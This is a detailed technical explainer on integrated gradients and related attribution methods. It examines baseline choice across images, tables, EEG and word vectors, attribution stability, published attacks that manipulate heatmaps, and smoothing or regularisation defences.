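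Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes the test as a metric. By default it subtracts 1 from the data, adjusts the bias and checks whether the attributions stay the same. It can only shift all features by the same constant, so it cannot reproduce the checkerboard. A black baseline that the user's code recalculates from the shifted data would pass, even though it would fail under a shift that varies across features. The documentation mislabels the metric as a completeness test, although complete methods with a fixed baseline generally fail it.

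Later citations of the experiment can omit the role of the baseline. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) summarises it as showing that methods give different explanations after a constant shift despite identical outputs. Some methods do, but the plain gradient gives the same explanation, as does integrated gradients if the baseline moves with the data.

### Data without a natural zero

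The reply works best when the user can describe the baseline without reference to the encoding, for example as "a black image", and then convert it to the numbers the network expects. Tan's MNIST networks use pixel values from −0.42 to 2.82, so black is −0.42 and an image of zeros is dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white.

Even for images, a black baseline does not always represent absence. On scanned paper, the ink is dark and the page is bright, so a white image better represents an empty page. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also found that the choice between ordinary baselines (black, average and blurred images) affects the results considerably.

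Reversing the brightness scale can have a similar effect to shifting it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to networks that distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, some of which carried a translucent watermark. Overall, the methods gave the watermark much less importance when small numbers represented bright pixels. For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the formula alone can produce such a difference. A bright pixel's value of 0.9 becomes 0.1 on the reversed scale, so its distance from the baseline is one ninth of what it was. Affine scale invariance covers this case too, but only if the user changes the baseline from 0 to 1.

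Columns in tabular data often have no value that means absence. Analysts commonly standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero represents the average in that dataset. Suppose two hospitals use the same linear model, in which each year of age adds 0.02 to a risk score, but each standardises age using its own patients, whose average ages are 50 and 60. With a zero baseline, a 70-year-old's age receives an attribution of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 at the first hospital and 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 at the second, although both predict the same risk. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change these attributions, because zero still represents the average age.

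In the diabetes data used by Sundararajan and Najmi, the meaning of zero depends on this preparation. When all features are zero, their linear model predicts 154.15, close to the average disease score in the dataset, so zero represents roughly an average patient. If the table contained the raw measurements, zero would describe a patient with no body mass and no blood pressure.

Medical signals raise the same problem. Electrodes that record the brain's electrical activity measure voltage relative to a reference, so zero means only that there is no difference from that reference. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from such recordings, treats a zero baseline as "complete signal absence". It also tests a baseline of random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. Adding a constant to all the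 data shifts this baseline by the same amount.

In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) reject the zero baseline because no physiological condition produces a heart recording of zeros. They use a recording of the person at rest as the baseline, which matches how cardiologists read a change in the signal. "Shift-invariant" in their title refers to shifts in time. They slide the resting recording through a full heartbeat to find the best alignment with the recording to be explained, because the two may start at different points in the heartbeat.

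Their alignment rule multiplies the two recordings point by point, adds up the products and selects the position where the total is largest in absolute value. Adding a constant to both recordings can change which position it selects. If two positions give totals of −5 and 4, the rule selects the first. The added constant could raise each total by 2, to −3 and 6, and the rule would then select the second, giving a different baseline. Fixing the alignment before adding the constant would avoid the problem.

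Climate data have a clearer reference point. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of Earth-system models, uses the long-term average of each variable as the baseline. This average moves with the data under any shift, and it lets climate scientists explain why a prediction differs from the one for average conditions, which is a question they ask in practice.

### Word vectors and neutral predictions

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline of zero vectors, but the zero point of a word vector can be arbitrary. Language models such as BERT add a vector for each word to a vector for its position in the text. If we add m to every word vector and subtract m from every position vector, the sums stay the same, and so does the prediction for every text. By the identity, a zero baseline for the new word vectors corresponds to −m in the original model, so the attributions for the words can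 change. We cannot tell from the predictions alone which version has the right zero. A baseline made from the model's own vector for a blank or masked word would also shift by m, which avoids this particular problem.

Implementation invariance does not apply here either, because integrated gradients treats the word vectors as the input, and the two models respond differently to the same vectors. However, a user who thinks of the words as the input sees two models that give the same output for every text but get different explanations.

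*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) studies a related problem with gradients for a network's parameters. An attention head is a component that controls how words influence one another. Multiplying one set of its weights by a constant and dividing a matching set by the same constant leaves every output unchanged, but it changes the sizes of the gradients that some engineers use to decide which heads to remove. In a model that classifies film reviews, two versions with identical predictions differed in 4 of the 22 heads chosen for removal, and their accuracies after removal were 50.92% and 94.84%. Kim exempts attributions for input features from this problem because the function alone determines them. These experiments qualify that claim, since the function determines integrated gradients only once the user has fixed the baseline in the same coordinates as the input.

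Another way to choose a baseline is to look at the model's output. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that process molecules, justifies its zero baseline by checking that all its networks predict "no pattern" there. This check can detect some harmful shifts, because the shifted network's output at zero is F₁(−m), which may no longer be neutral. It would not detect the shift in the product example, because the baselines (0, 0) and (−1, 0) both give an output of 0, even though their attributions are (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0) respectively.

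In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) cite the shift experiments as evidence that the zero baseline is unreliable. They propose choosing the baseline from the decision boundary, the set of inputs where a classifier gives the classes equal scores. The boundary shifts with the data, so a baseline at the corresponding point on it passes the test. But the boundary usually contains many points, so a user needs another rule to select one. Suppose a classifier's output is x₁·x₂ and the sign of the output determines the class. The boundary consists of the two axes, and its nearest points to the input (1, 1) are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₂ with the first baseline and to x₁ with the second.

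## Experiments that change the input slightly

Shifting all the data requires a matching change to the network. A simpler experiment keeps the network and the baseline fixed and changes one input by an amount too small to notice. The gap example |x₁ − x₂| proves that the attributions can jump after such a change, but it does not show how large the changes in attributions are in trained networks.

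Researchers have used two methods to measure how small input changes affect attributions. Some sample or search the inputs near a given one for the largest change in attribution per unit of change in the input. Others optimise a small perturbation to change the attribution as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same.

### Local Lipschitz estimates

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the estimate

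L(x) = max over z of ‖A(x) − A(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖

where A is the attribution method, z is any input close to x, and ‖·‖ is the usual length of a list of numbers. A global Lipschitz constant also compares distant inputs, whose explanations have no reason to agree. The local estimate compares only neighbours. For data made of categories, where small changes make no sense, the researchers compared real examples that lie close together.

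To find the maximum, they used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input to try. They limited each feature's change to 0.1 and the search to 200 attributions. They tested integrated gradients and other methods on a convolutional network with 100 MNIST digits. Small perturbations considerably changed every method's explanations. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, did worst. In a separate ImageNet example, a perturbation changed the probability of "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the plain gradient's heatmap look very different.

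Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that no value of the estimate is ideal in itself, and use it to compare methods. But the estimate depends on the scale of the attributions, which differs between methods. For the linear model 3x, which is stable, the estimate is 0 for the plain gradient and 3 for integrated gradients, because the integrated gradients attribution must change with the output.

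### Perturbations designed to change the attribution

A random search can easily miss the worst direction among thousands of pixels. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, therefore adapted the technique that produces adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network predict the wrong class. Their version keeps the class and changes the explanation:

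1. Compute the attributions and note the k pixels that rank highest.
2. Work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would reduce the share of attribution that those k pixels receive, and move every pixel slightly in that direction.
3. Undo any change that exceeds a limit ε per pixel, and repeat 300 times.
4. Among the images that keep the original label, return the one with the largest change in attribution.

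Other versions move the centre of the heatmap as far as possible or increase attribution in a chosen region. The search uses the network's second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the researchers replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search and tested the resulting images on the original network.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" reports attacks on integrated gradients, the plain gradient and DeepLIFT, using 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, had classified correctly. Integrated gradients used 100 steps and the average colour as its baseline. A targeted attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 moved the focus of the heatmap from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, while the predicted label remained "trailer truck". The attacks worked on all three methods, although integrated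 gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested random noise by raising or lowering each pixel by 8 at random. For each of the three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in that group on average, but the overall shape of the heatmaps did not change much. Someone who relies on individual pixels would therefore find these explanations unstable, even though the highlighted object might look the same.

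Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the heatmap imitate an arbitrary picture. Their search minimises

‖A(z) − T‖² + γ × ‖F(z) − F(x)‖²

where z is the altered image, T is the desired heatmap and F is the list of outputs for all classes. The setting γ controls how strongly the search protects the outputs. This is stricter than keeping the label, which allows the class score to move and therefore, by completeness, the sum of the attributions.

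The researchers attacked six methods, including integrated gradients, on VGG-16, a standard image network, using 100 ImageNet images for each method. They gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat, and made another image's heatmap read "this explanation was manipulated". No predicted class changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results. This attack changes only the image, whereas producing the hand-drawn cat in the input-shift experiments required altering the network's biases.

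Failing to find a small perturbation that greatly changes an attribution doesn't prove that the attribution is stable. Wang and colleagues found that, on 200 ImageNet images, perturbations designed to change the plain gradient changed integrated gradients about as much as perturbations designed against integrated gradients had in a larger test. The attack on integrated gradients ran for only 50 steps and probably hadn't found the worst case.

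### Unstable explanations of unstable models

Ghorbani and colleagues say that their results do not show that the attribution methods are broken. The plain gradient gives the slopes at a given input. If the slopes differ at the altered image, two very different heatmaps can both be correct, and the instability is in the network.

The same defence applies to integrated gradients but is less useful to someone who wants to understand the network's output for a particular photograph. Two almost identical photographs can have the same slopes but different attributions because the network responds differently to their darkened copies. The attributions then describe the path correctly, even though the network behaves the same way near both photographs.

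None of this shows whether the network started to depend on the cloud above the truck. An experimenter could test this by blanking out the cloud in both photographs. If the score for "trailer truck" falls much further in the altered photograph, the network has started to depend on the cloud. If the score falls by the same small amount in both, the new heatmap is misleading about what the prediction depends on. As in other tests that remove pixels, the edited photographs may look unnatural.

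Whether an explanation should be more stable than the model depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that uses both the object and some background noise, with the relevant noise varying from image to image. An engineer debugging the classifier needs to see the noisy pixels, but a scientist studying the objects needs the features that matter consistently, so the scientist's explanation may have to be more stable than the classifier.

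### Curvature as the cause

Dombrowski and colleagues explain their attack geometrically. With two features, the inputs that share an output form a curve, like a contour line on a map. With more features, they form a surface. The gradient is perpendicular to this curve or surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it greatly changes the gradient's direction without changing the output.

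A network that computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which equals the larger of the two features, has contours with right-angled corners. On one side of the corner the slopes are (1, 0), and on the other they are (0, 1). Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, rounds the corner:

softplus(x) = log(1 + e^(βx)) / β

A larger β brings softplus closer to ReLU. Curvature is the angle the gradient turns per unit of distance along the contour. It equals β/√2 at the middle of the rounded corner, which is about 71 for β = 100 and 0.71 for β = 1.

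For networks with softplus activations of parameter β, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the direction of the gradient changes by at most β × C × d between two nearby inputs with the same output. Here d is the distance between the inputs along the surface of points that share that output, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem covers only the plain gradient. The corresponding result for integrated gradients is the earlier bound for smooth models, which also shrinks when the model's gradient changes more slowly.

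Ghorbani and colleagues add that attacks are more effective when there are many features, and the small CIFAR-10 images were indeed harder to attack than ImageNet photographs. In their example, a model is a curved function of a weighted sum of 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01. Changing every feature by only 0.01 changes the sum by 1, which can change the slopes a lot. But this example does not explain why the ranking of pixels changes, because all the slopes in such a model grow or shrink by the same factor, so the normalised gradient heatmap stays the same. Changing the ranking requires a model that combines several such sums.

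### Smoothing the model

If curvature causes the instability, reducing it should help. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the ReLU network for predictions but computed the explanations on a copy that used softplus instead, with β around 1. This largely restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images for all six methods. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanations were also less successful. For the plain gradient, this method takes one pass through the network, whereas averaging over noisy copies of the image typically takes 10 to 50.

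However, the explanation now describes a different network. In the gap example with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.995), smoothing with β = 1 changes the attributions from (1, −0.995) to about (0.00125, −0.00124). They no longer jump, but they sum to 0.000006, which satisfies completeness for the smoothed network but not for the original network, whose output is 0.005.

Smoothing also breaks implementation invariance. ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x)/2 are the same function, but replacing ReLU with softplus (β = 1) gives them slopes of 0.73 and 0.88 at x = 1, so their explanations differ.

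Training a smoother network avoids these problems because the network being explained is also the one that makes the predictions. Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the curvature of the training loss, which measures the network's errors. The class scores of a ReLU network have no curvature away from the kinks, but the loss does, because it converts the scores into probabilities. The penalty therefore limits the slopes of the scores without measuring the kinks themselves.

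They trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 500 images, limiting the change to each pixel to between 2 and 16 brightness levels. The table shows the results for integrated gradients under the attack on the top-ranked pixels, averaged over this range of limits. A rank correlation of 1 means the order of the pixels did not change, and a cosine distance of 0 means the two heatmaps are proportional.

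| Training | Rank correlation | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Curvature penalty | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Penalty on changes in integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Adversarial training teaches the network to classify deliberately perturbed images correctly. It improved the attributions about as much as the curvature penalty did, although it doesn't target them. On ImageNet, adversarial training raised the rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.96. The penalty on integrated gradients gave the most stable results on CIFAR-10, but that network's training accuracy was only 49.5%, compared with 81.2% for the curvature penalty and 82.9% for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues had trouble training it reliably, so their settings may partly explain the low accuracy. Tripling their own curvature penalty also reduced training accuracy, from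 81% to 62%.

Which attribution method looks most stable depends on the measure. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network under the same attack, integrated gradients had the best rank correlation and cosine distance of the four methods tested, but the centre of its heatmap moved about 1.5 times as far as SmoothGrad's. A method that averages gradients over a uniform neighbourhood kept almost all of its top-ranked pixels but had a worse cosine distance than integrated gradients.

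*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) builds the smoothing into the network's activation functions. It subtracts a constant from softplus so that the function approaches the straight line x/2 when β is small and ReLU when β is large. The network learns β during training, with a penalty on large values, so it can keep a sharp bend where the task needs one.

### Entropy-regularized integrated gradients

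Users often cannot retrain a network. Myana and colleagues change the attribution method instead. Their variant, entropy-regularized integrated gradients (ERIG), divides each small change in output along the straight path among the features with the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope for feature i at that point and τ is the temperature. The formula comes from choosing the most even weights possible while keeping the weighted average of the squared slopes above a threshold. With τ = 3 and two features whose slopes are 2 and 0, the weights are 79% and 21%. If the slopes are 0.1 and 0, the weights are 50.1% and 49.9%, so the method barely distinguishes a feature with a small effect from one with none.

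The paper's stability theorem assumes a model with Lipschitz constant K whose gradient has Lipschitz constant L. For a path of length P and a very small change in the input, the attributions change per unit of distance by at most

K + L × P/2 + K² × L × P/(2τ)

Raising the temperature shrinks only the last term, which comes from changes in the weights. Myana and colleagues contrast this with integrated gradients, which has no setting to control the effect of changing slopes. But the theorem does not show that ERIG is more stable. Under the same assumptions, the earlier argument for smooth models gives an upper limit of K + L × W/2 on the change in integrated gradients, where W is the largest difference between input and baseline in any single feature. W is never larger than P. With 16 features that each differ by 1, K = 2 and L = 1, the limit is 2.5 for integrated gradients. For ERIG it is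 6.7 at τ = 3, and it stays above 4 at any temperature. These are only upper limits, so the case for ERIG depends on the measurements.

The researchers tested six networks on 100 ImageNet images, with a black baseline and 200 steps. They tried 50 random perturbations of each image and recorded the largest change in the attributions. They also ran an optimised attack like those in the 2017 and 2019 papers. The table shows the relative change in the attributions divided by the relative change in the image, a ratio that does not depend on the scale of the attributions. The last three networks are transformers, the architecture also used in language models.

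| Network | Integrated gradients, random | ERIG, random | Integrated gradients, attack | ERIG, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 1.1 | 117.3 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 1.3 | 65.0 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 2.2 | 40.6 | 11.1 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 4.9 | 52.3 | 4.4 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 1.6 | 65.5 | 4.1 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 0.8 | 77.7 | 1.9 |

By this measure, ERIG is 4 to 84 times as stable under random perturbations. For integrated gradients on EVA-02, the attack produced a lower value than random perturbations did, which again shows that such searches do not find the true maximum. The attack maximised the angle between the heatmaps rather than this ratio, and kept only three altered versions of each image.

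The paper's main claim, an improvement of up to four orders of magnitude, is based on the plain distance between heatmaps, which also shrinks when a method spreads the attribution more evenly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the output changes by 0.01, the distance is 0.01 when one value receives the whole change and 388 times smaller when all the values share it equally.

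The two measures can rank the methods differently. On a transformer trained to recognise breeds of cats and dogs, ERIG reduced the plain distance from 0.606 to 0.0064. But the relative measure rose from 10.2 to 26.0, so ERIG was less stable than integrated gradients by that measure.

In tests that reveal or remove pixels in order of attribution, ERIG beat integrated gradients on most measures. Its heatmaps also overlapped more with the labelled objects, so it does more than flatten the heatmap. But an older method that weights features directly by their squared slopes scored almost the same in the pixel tests, so most of the improvement there seems to come from squaring the slopes rather than from the temperature. Each step of ERIG takes about 25% longer than a step of integrated gradients.

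ERIG's larger drawback is that it breaks the dummy and linearity axioms, though it keeps completeness. It broke dummy in the earlier example, where the model x₁ got attributions of (0.58, 0.42) at τ = 3. Under linearity, doubling that model's output should double the attributions to about (1.17, 0.83), but ERIG gives (1.58, 0.42).

Squaring the slopes also hides whether a feature raises or lowers the output. For x₁ − x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5), integrated gradients gives (1, −0.5). ERIG gives (0.25, 0.25) at every temperature because the squared slopes are equal. The attribution to x₂ is therefore positive, even though x₂ lowers the output.

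Myana and colleagues tested a version that restores the sign of each slope. In this example it gives (0.25, −0.25), which has the right signs but sums to 0 instead of 0.5. Its heatmaps overlapped the objects better on all six networks, but it did worse in every pixel test. It also lost much of the stability, because a slope close to zero can change sign after a tiny perturbation. On ResNet101, its relative change under random perturbations was 41.6, compared with 30.3 for integrated gradients.

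## Comparisons of one prediction under different baselines

The baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two cases of a general formula for the product x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). From a baseline (a, b), the straight path is x₁ = a + α(1 − a) and x₂ = b + α(1 − b). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises steadily from b to 1 and so averages (1 + b)/2, while x₁ itself changes by 1 − a. With the same reasoning for x₂, the attributions are

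- for x₁: (1 − a)(1 + b)/2
- for x₂: (1 − b)(1 + a)/2

They add up to 1 − ab, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, as completeness requires.

| Baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) reduces the total attribution. Moving it from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) leaves the total unchanged but gives x₂ three times as much attribution as x₁.

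Sundararajan and colleagues advised users to pick a baseline where the model's output is close to zero. The shifted versions of this model showed that this advice does not determine how the attribution is divided between the inputs. The output is 0 at every baseline (a, 0), but x₁ receives all of the attribution when a = −1 and none when a = 1.

### Features that match the baseline

With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ has the same value in the baseline and the input, so its attribution is zero whatever the model. Black pixels therefore receive zero attribution under a black baseline, even if they make up the object that the network recognised. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a killer whale, in which the method does not highlight the animal's black parts.

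A two-pixel model shows how much the choice of baseline colour can matter. Let the score for "killer whale" be (1 − x₁)·x₂, where 0 is black and 1 is white, so the score is highest when the first pixel is black and the second is white. The input (0, 1) therefore scores 1, and flipping either pixel would reduce the score to 0.

| Baseline | Attribution of the black pixel | Attribution of the white pixel |
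|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Opposite colours (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the first two baselines, any other monotone path would also give zero attribution to a feature whose baseline value equals its input value, because that value stays constant along the path. The Shapley–Shubik rule gives such a feature zero attribution too.

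A grey baseline avoids the problem here only because neither pixel is grey. Any constant-colour baseline gives zero attribution to pixels of its own colour and shrinks the attributions of pixels close to that colour.

Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the blind spot follows from the purpose of a baseline. The baseline values represent missing information, and a missing feature should get no credit. But a value chosen to mean "missing" usually has another meaning too. In their example, a medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were 0, a zero baseline would give it no attribution, although that level would be fatal.

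### What image baselines assume

Sturmfels and colleagues used Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, to compare several alternatives to a constant-colour baseline. Each alternative represents missing information differently and has its own weakness.

| Baseline | Construction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Give each pixel the allowed value furthest from its own | The baseline still contains much of the original image |
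| Blurred | Replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random from the allowed range | Some pixels match the input by chance and lose their credit |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the image itself | The same chance matches occur |
| Training images | Use real images from the training data | One image can match the input in places, so the method needs many |

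Expected gradients, a method from earlier work by Erion and colleagues, averages the attributions over many random baselines to reduce the effect of chance matches. A black pixel then loses credit only for the baseline images that are also black at that position. The averaged attributions still satisfy completeness, but they now sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. Expected gradients also takes more samples to calculate accurately than integrated gradients with one baseline.

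Averaging attributions over many baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data, with a correlation of 0.8. For the product model at (1, 1), the average baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (0.5, 0.5). Using each training point as a baseline and averaging the results gives (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1 for each feature. These attributions sum to 0.2 because the model's output is 1 at this input and averages 0.8 over the training data.

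The Gaussian baseline raises a different problem because its noise is centred on the image being explained. In a linear model, equal upward and downward changes to a feature's baseline value cancel out, so every feature's average attribution is zero unless clipping to the allowed range makes the noise asymmetric. With this baseline, expected gradients compares an image with noisy copies of itself, which is a much narrower comparison than comparing it with a black image.

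Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by replacing the pixels with the highest attributions in 1,000 correctly classified images, using either an average value or a blurred version. The network's score fell fastest for attributions that used training images or uniform noise as the baseline. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline does better when it removes information the same way the test does.

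In a second test, they removed a box around the centre of each heatmap. All the baselines performed similarly, and only slightly better than random heatmaps, perhaps because most photographs have the object in the middle. They did not name a best baseline, and they warned that they had used 500 samples for every method, although random baselines need more samples than constant ones.

### Tables of data and brain recordings

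In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison of integrated gradients and three other attribution methods on five tabular datasets about human movement, credit card fraud, crime in US communities, spam email and the risk of reoffending. For each combination of method and baseline, they replaced the features that had the highest attributions with random noise and measured the drop in the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

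No baseline was always best. A constant, a blurred copy of the input, Gaussian noise and a sample of training data all did well on average across the datasets. Uniform noise and the maximum distance baseline often did little better than removing features at random. Uniform noise had done well on images, so a ranking of baselines from one kind of data may not hold for another.

Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data. Uniform noise can combine values that never occur together in a real record, and the maximum distance baseline pushes every feature to an extreme. This explanation fits the training sample and constant zero baselines. Zero is the average of the continuous columns because the researchers had standardised them. The explanation fits the Gaussian baseline less well, since that noise is centred on the record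 being explained rather than on the average record.

Two of the results provide little evidence about baselines. All the baselines performed equally well on the fraud data, but the columns in that dataset came from a statistical procedure that concentrates information in the first few, so removing those columns hurts the classifier whichever baseline is used. The second result concerns blurring, which has no clear meaning in a table because the columns have no natural neighbours. Haug and colleagues averaged the blurred baseline over 1,000 random column orders, and it then behaved almost exactly like a constant baseline.

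Šarčević and Frid (2026) found less dependence on the baseline in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models in Depression*. They trained networks to detect depression from brain recordings of 140 people, half of them patients. They then used integrated gradients to rank the 19 electrodes by importance and repeated the calculation with a second baseline. The two rankings agreed closely in all five rounds of training and testing, and the sets of top electrodes varied little. However, they describe the second baseline inconsistently, as random noise in the methods section and as specific to each person in the results section.

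This is reassuring for the ranking of electrodes but not for single predictions. Šarčević and Frid took absolute values and averaged them over time, over each person's recording segments and over people before ranking the electrodes. Suppose one baseline gives two electrodes attributions of (1, 0) in one segment and (0, 1) in another, and a second baseline swaps the two results. The explanation for each segment changes completely, but the average is (0.5, 0.5) under both baselines. The researchers reported averages because they had also looked for short-term patterns within the recordings and found those attributions comparatively unstable.

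If the second baseline was noise, the comparison was also a mild test of how much the choice of baseline matters. The researchers had standardised each channel, so the zero baseline was the channel's average, and the noise varied around that average.

### Changing the baseline and changing the path

Many researchers have tried to improve integrated gradients by replacing the straight path while keeping a black baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (May 2026) reports figures for both the choice of path and the choice of baseline on the same task. Its method uses singular value decomposition to break the difference between baseline and image into simple patterns. The path adds the strongest patterns first, so large shapes appear before fine texture. Guided integrated gradients, which the paper uses for comparison, moves the pixels with the smallest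 gradients first.

The score, called DiffID, is the average confidence from an insertion test minus the average from a deletion test. The insertion test starts with an image whose pixels are missing and adds them back, highest attribution first. The deletion test removes pixels from the original image in the same order. Both tests record the network's confidence in its prediction as the pixels change. A good ranking makes confidence rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion, so a higher DiffID is better. In the paper's main comparison, integrated gradients on the ResNet18 network averages 0.256 for insertion and 0.097 for deletion, for a DiffID of 0.159.

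A separate experiment varied the baseline for 500 ImageNet photographs, again with ResNet18. The mean baseline is a plain image in the average colour.

| Path | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

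With a zero baseline, switching from the straight-line path to the spectral path raises the score by 0.189. Keeping the straight line and switching from the zero baseline to a blurred image raises it by 0.147, or 78% as much. The spectral path's lead over the straight line falls to 0.053 with the mean baseline and to 0.010 with the blurred one.

The ranking of the methods also changes with the baseline. Guided integrated gradients ranks first with the mean baseline and last with the blurred one. The paper's main comparison uses a zero baseline for all three methods, and the spectral path has its largest lead with that baseline. Comparing paths with only one baseline can therefore attribute an improvement to the path when a better baseline would also have produced it.

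That main comparison also includes a method whose path starts at a heavily blurred image and gradually removes the blur. It scores 0.312 on ResNet18, close to the 0.304 for a straight-line path from a blurred image. The two figures come from separate runs, but they suggest that much of this method's advantage comes from where the path starts.

The spectral path has the steadiest scores, which vary by 0.032 across the three baselines, compared with 0.147 for the straight line. The paper concludes that the spectral path is robust to the choice of baseline. But DiffID measures how well a heatmap ranks the pixels on average, and two quite different heatmaps can have the same score, so a steady score does not imply that the explanation of a given photograph stays the same. The experiment also covers only one network, and the paper gives no margin of error for a gap as small as 0.010.

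### Neutral predictions as a principle

One response to this dependence is to derive the baseline from the model. Tan argues that black images and noise are uninformative to people but not necessarily to a network, which may have learned to tell black images from white ones. Tan instead searches for the input whose predicted class probabilities have the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable, so a network that recognises ten digits would ideally assign each digit a probability of 10% at the baseline. The baseline does not depend on the image being explained, so one search per network is enough.

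In Tan's tests on small artificial datasets, where only some features determined the label, the constant baseline that gave the most accurate attributions was close to the point of highest entropy. The results on real images were mixed. Tan replaced the pixels that had positive attributions and measured how much the network's uncertainty increased, so higher scores are better. The table shows average scores for some of the baselines.

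| Baseline | MNIST, fully connected network | MNIST, convolutional network | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Blurred | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, any image | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
| Random heatmap, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

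The maximum entropy baselines score best on the two MNIST networks, with a different version ahead on each, and Gaussian noise scores best on ResNet18. The test favours Tan's proposal because it fills the removed pixels with values from the maximum entropy baseline and measures success by entropy.

A more basic problem is that many inputs can be equally neutral. Suppose x₁·x₂ is the difference between the scores of two classes. Every baseline (a, 0) then gives both classes a probability of 50%, but changing a can divide the credit between x₁ and x₂ in any proportion. Requiring equal probabilities for ten classes imposes only nine conditions on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so if one such image exists, there are generally many. The one the search finds depends on where it starts, and neutrality gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

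Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, handle this by fixing the neutral prediction instead of a neutral image. Their method works backwards from the input:

1. Set the goal, which is a prediction with the same probability for every class.
2. Plan a route from the current prediction to the goal. Fisher–Rao geometry, a standard way of measuring distance between probability distributions, determines the shortest one. Taking the square root of each probability turns every prediction into a point on a sphere, and the route is the arc between two points.
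3. Change the image in small steps so that its predictions stay close to the route.
4. Add up the slopes along the sequence of images, as in any path method.

For two classes with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the halfway point on the arc is about 72% and 28%. A plain average with the goal would give 70% and 30%.

Martino and Tschiatschek argue that this geometry is not arbitrary because, apart from scale, it is the only one that stays the same under transformations of the data that lose no relevant information. Their argument applies to the route between predictions, but many different changes to the image would produce the same change in prediction. The method selects among them using limits on step size and a preference for smooth changes.

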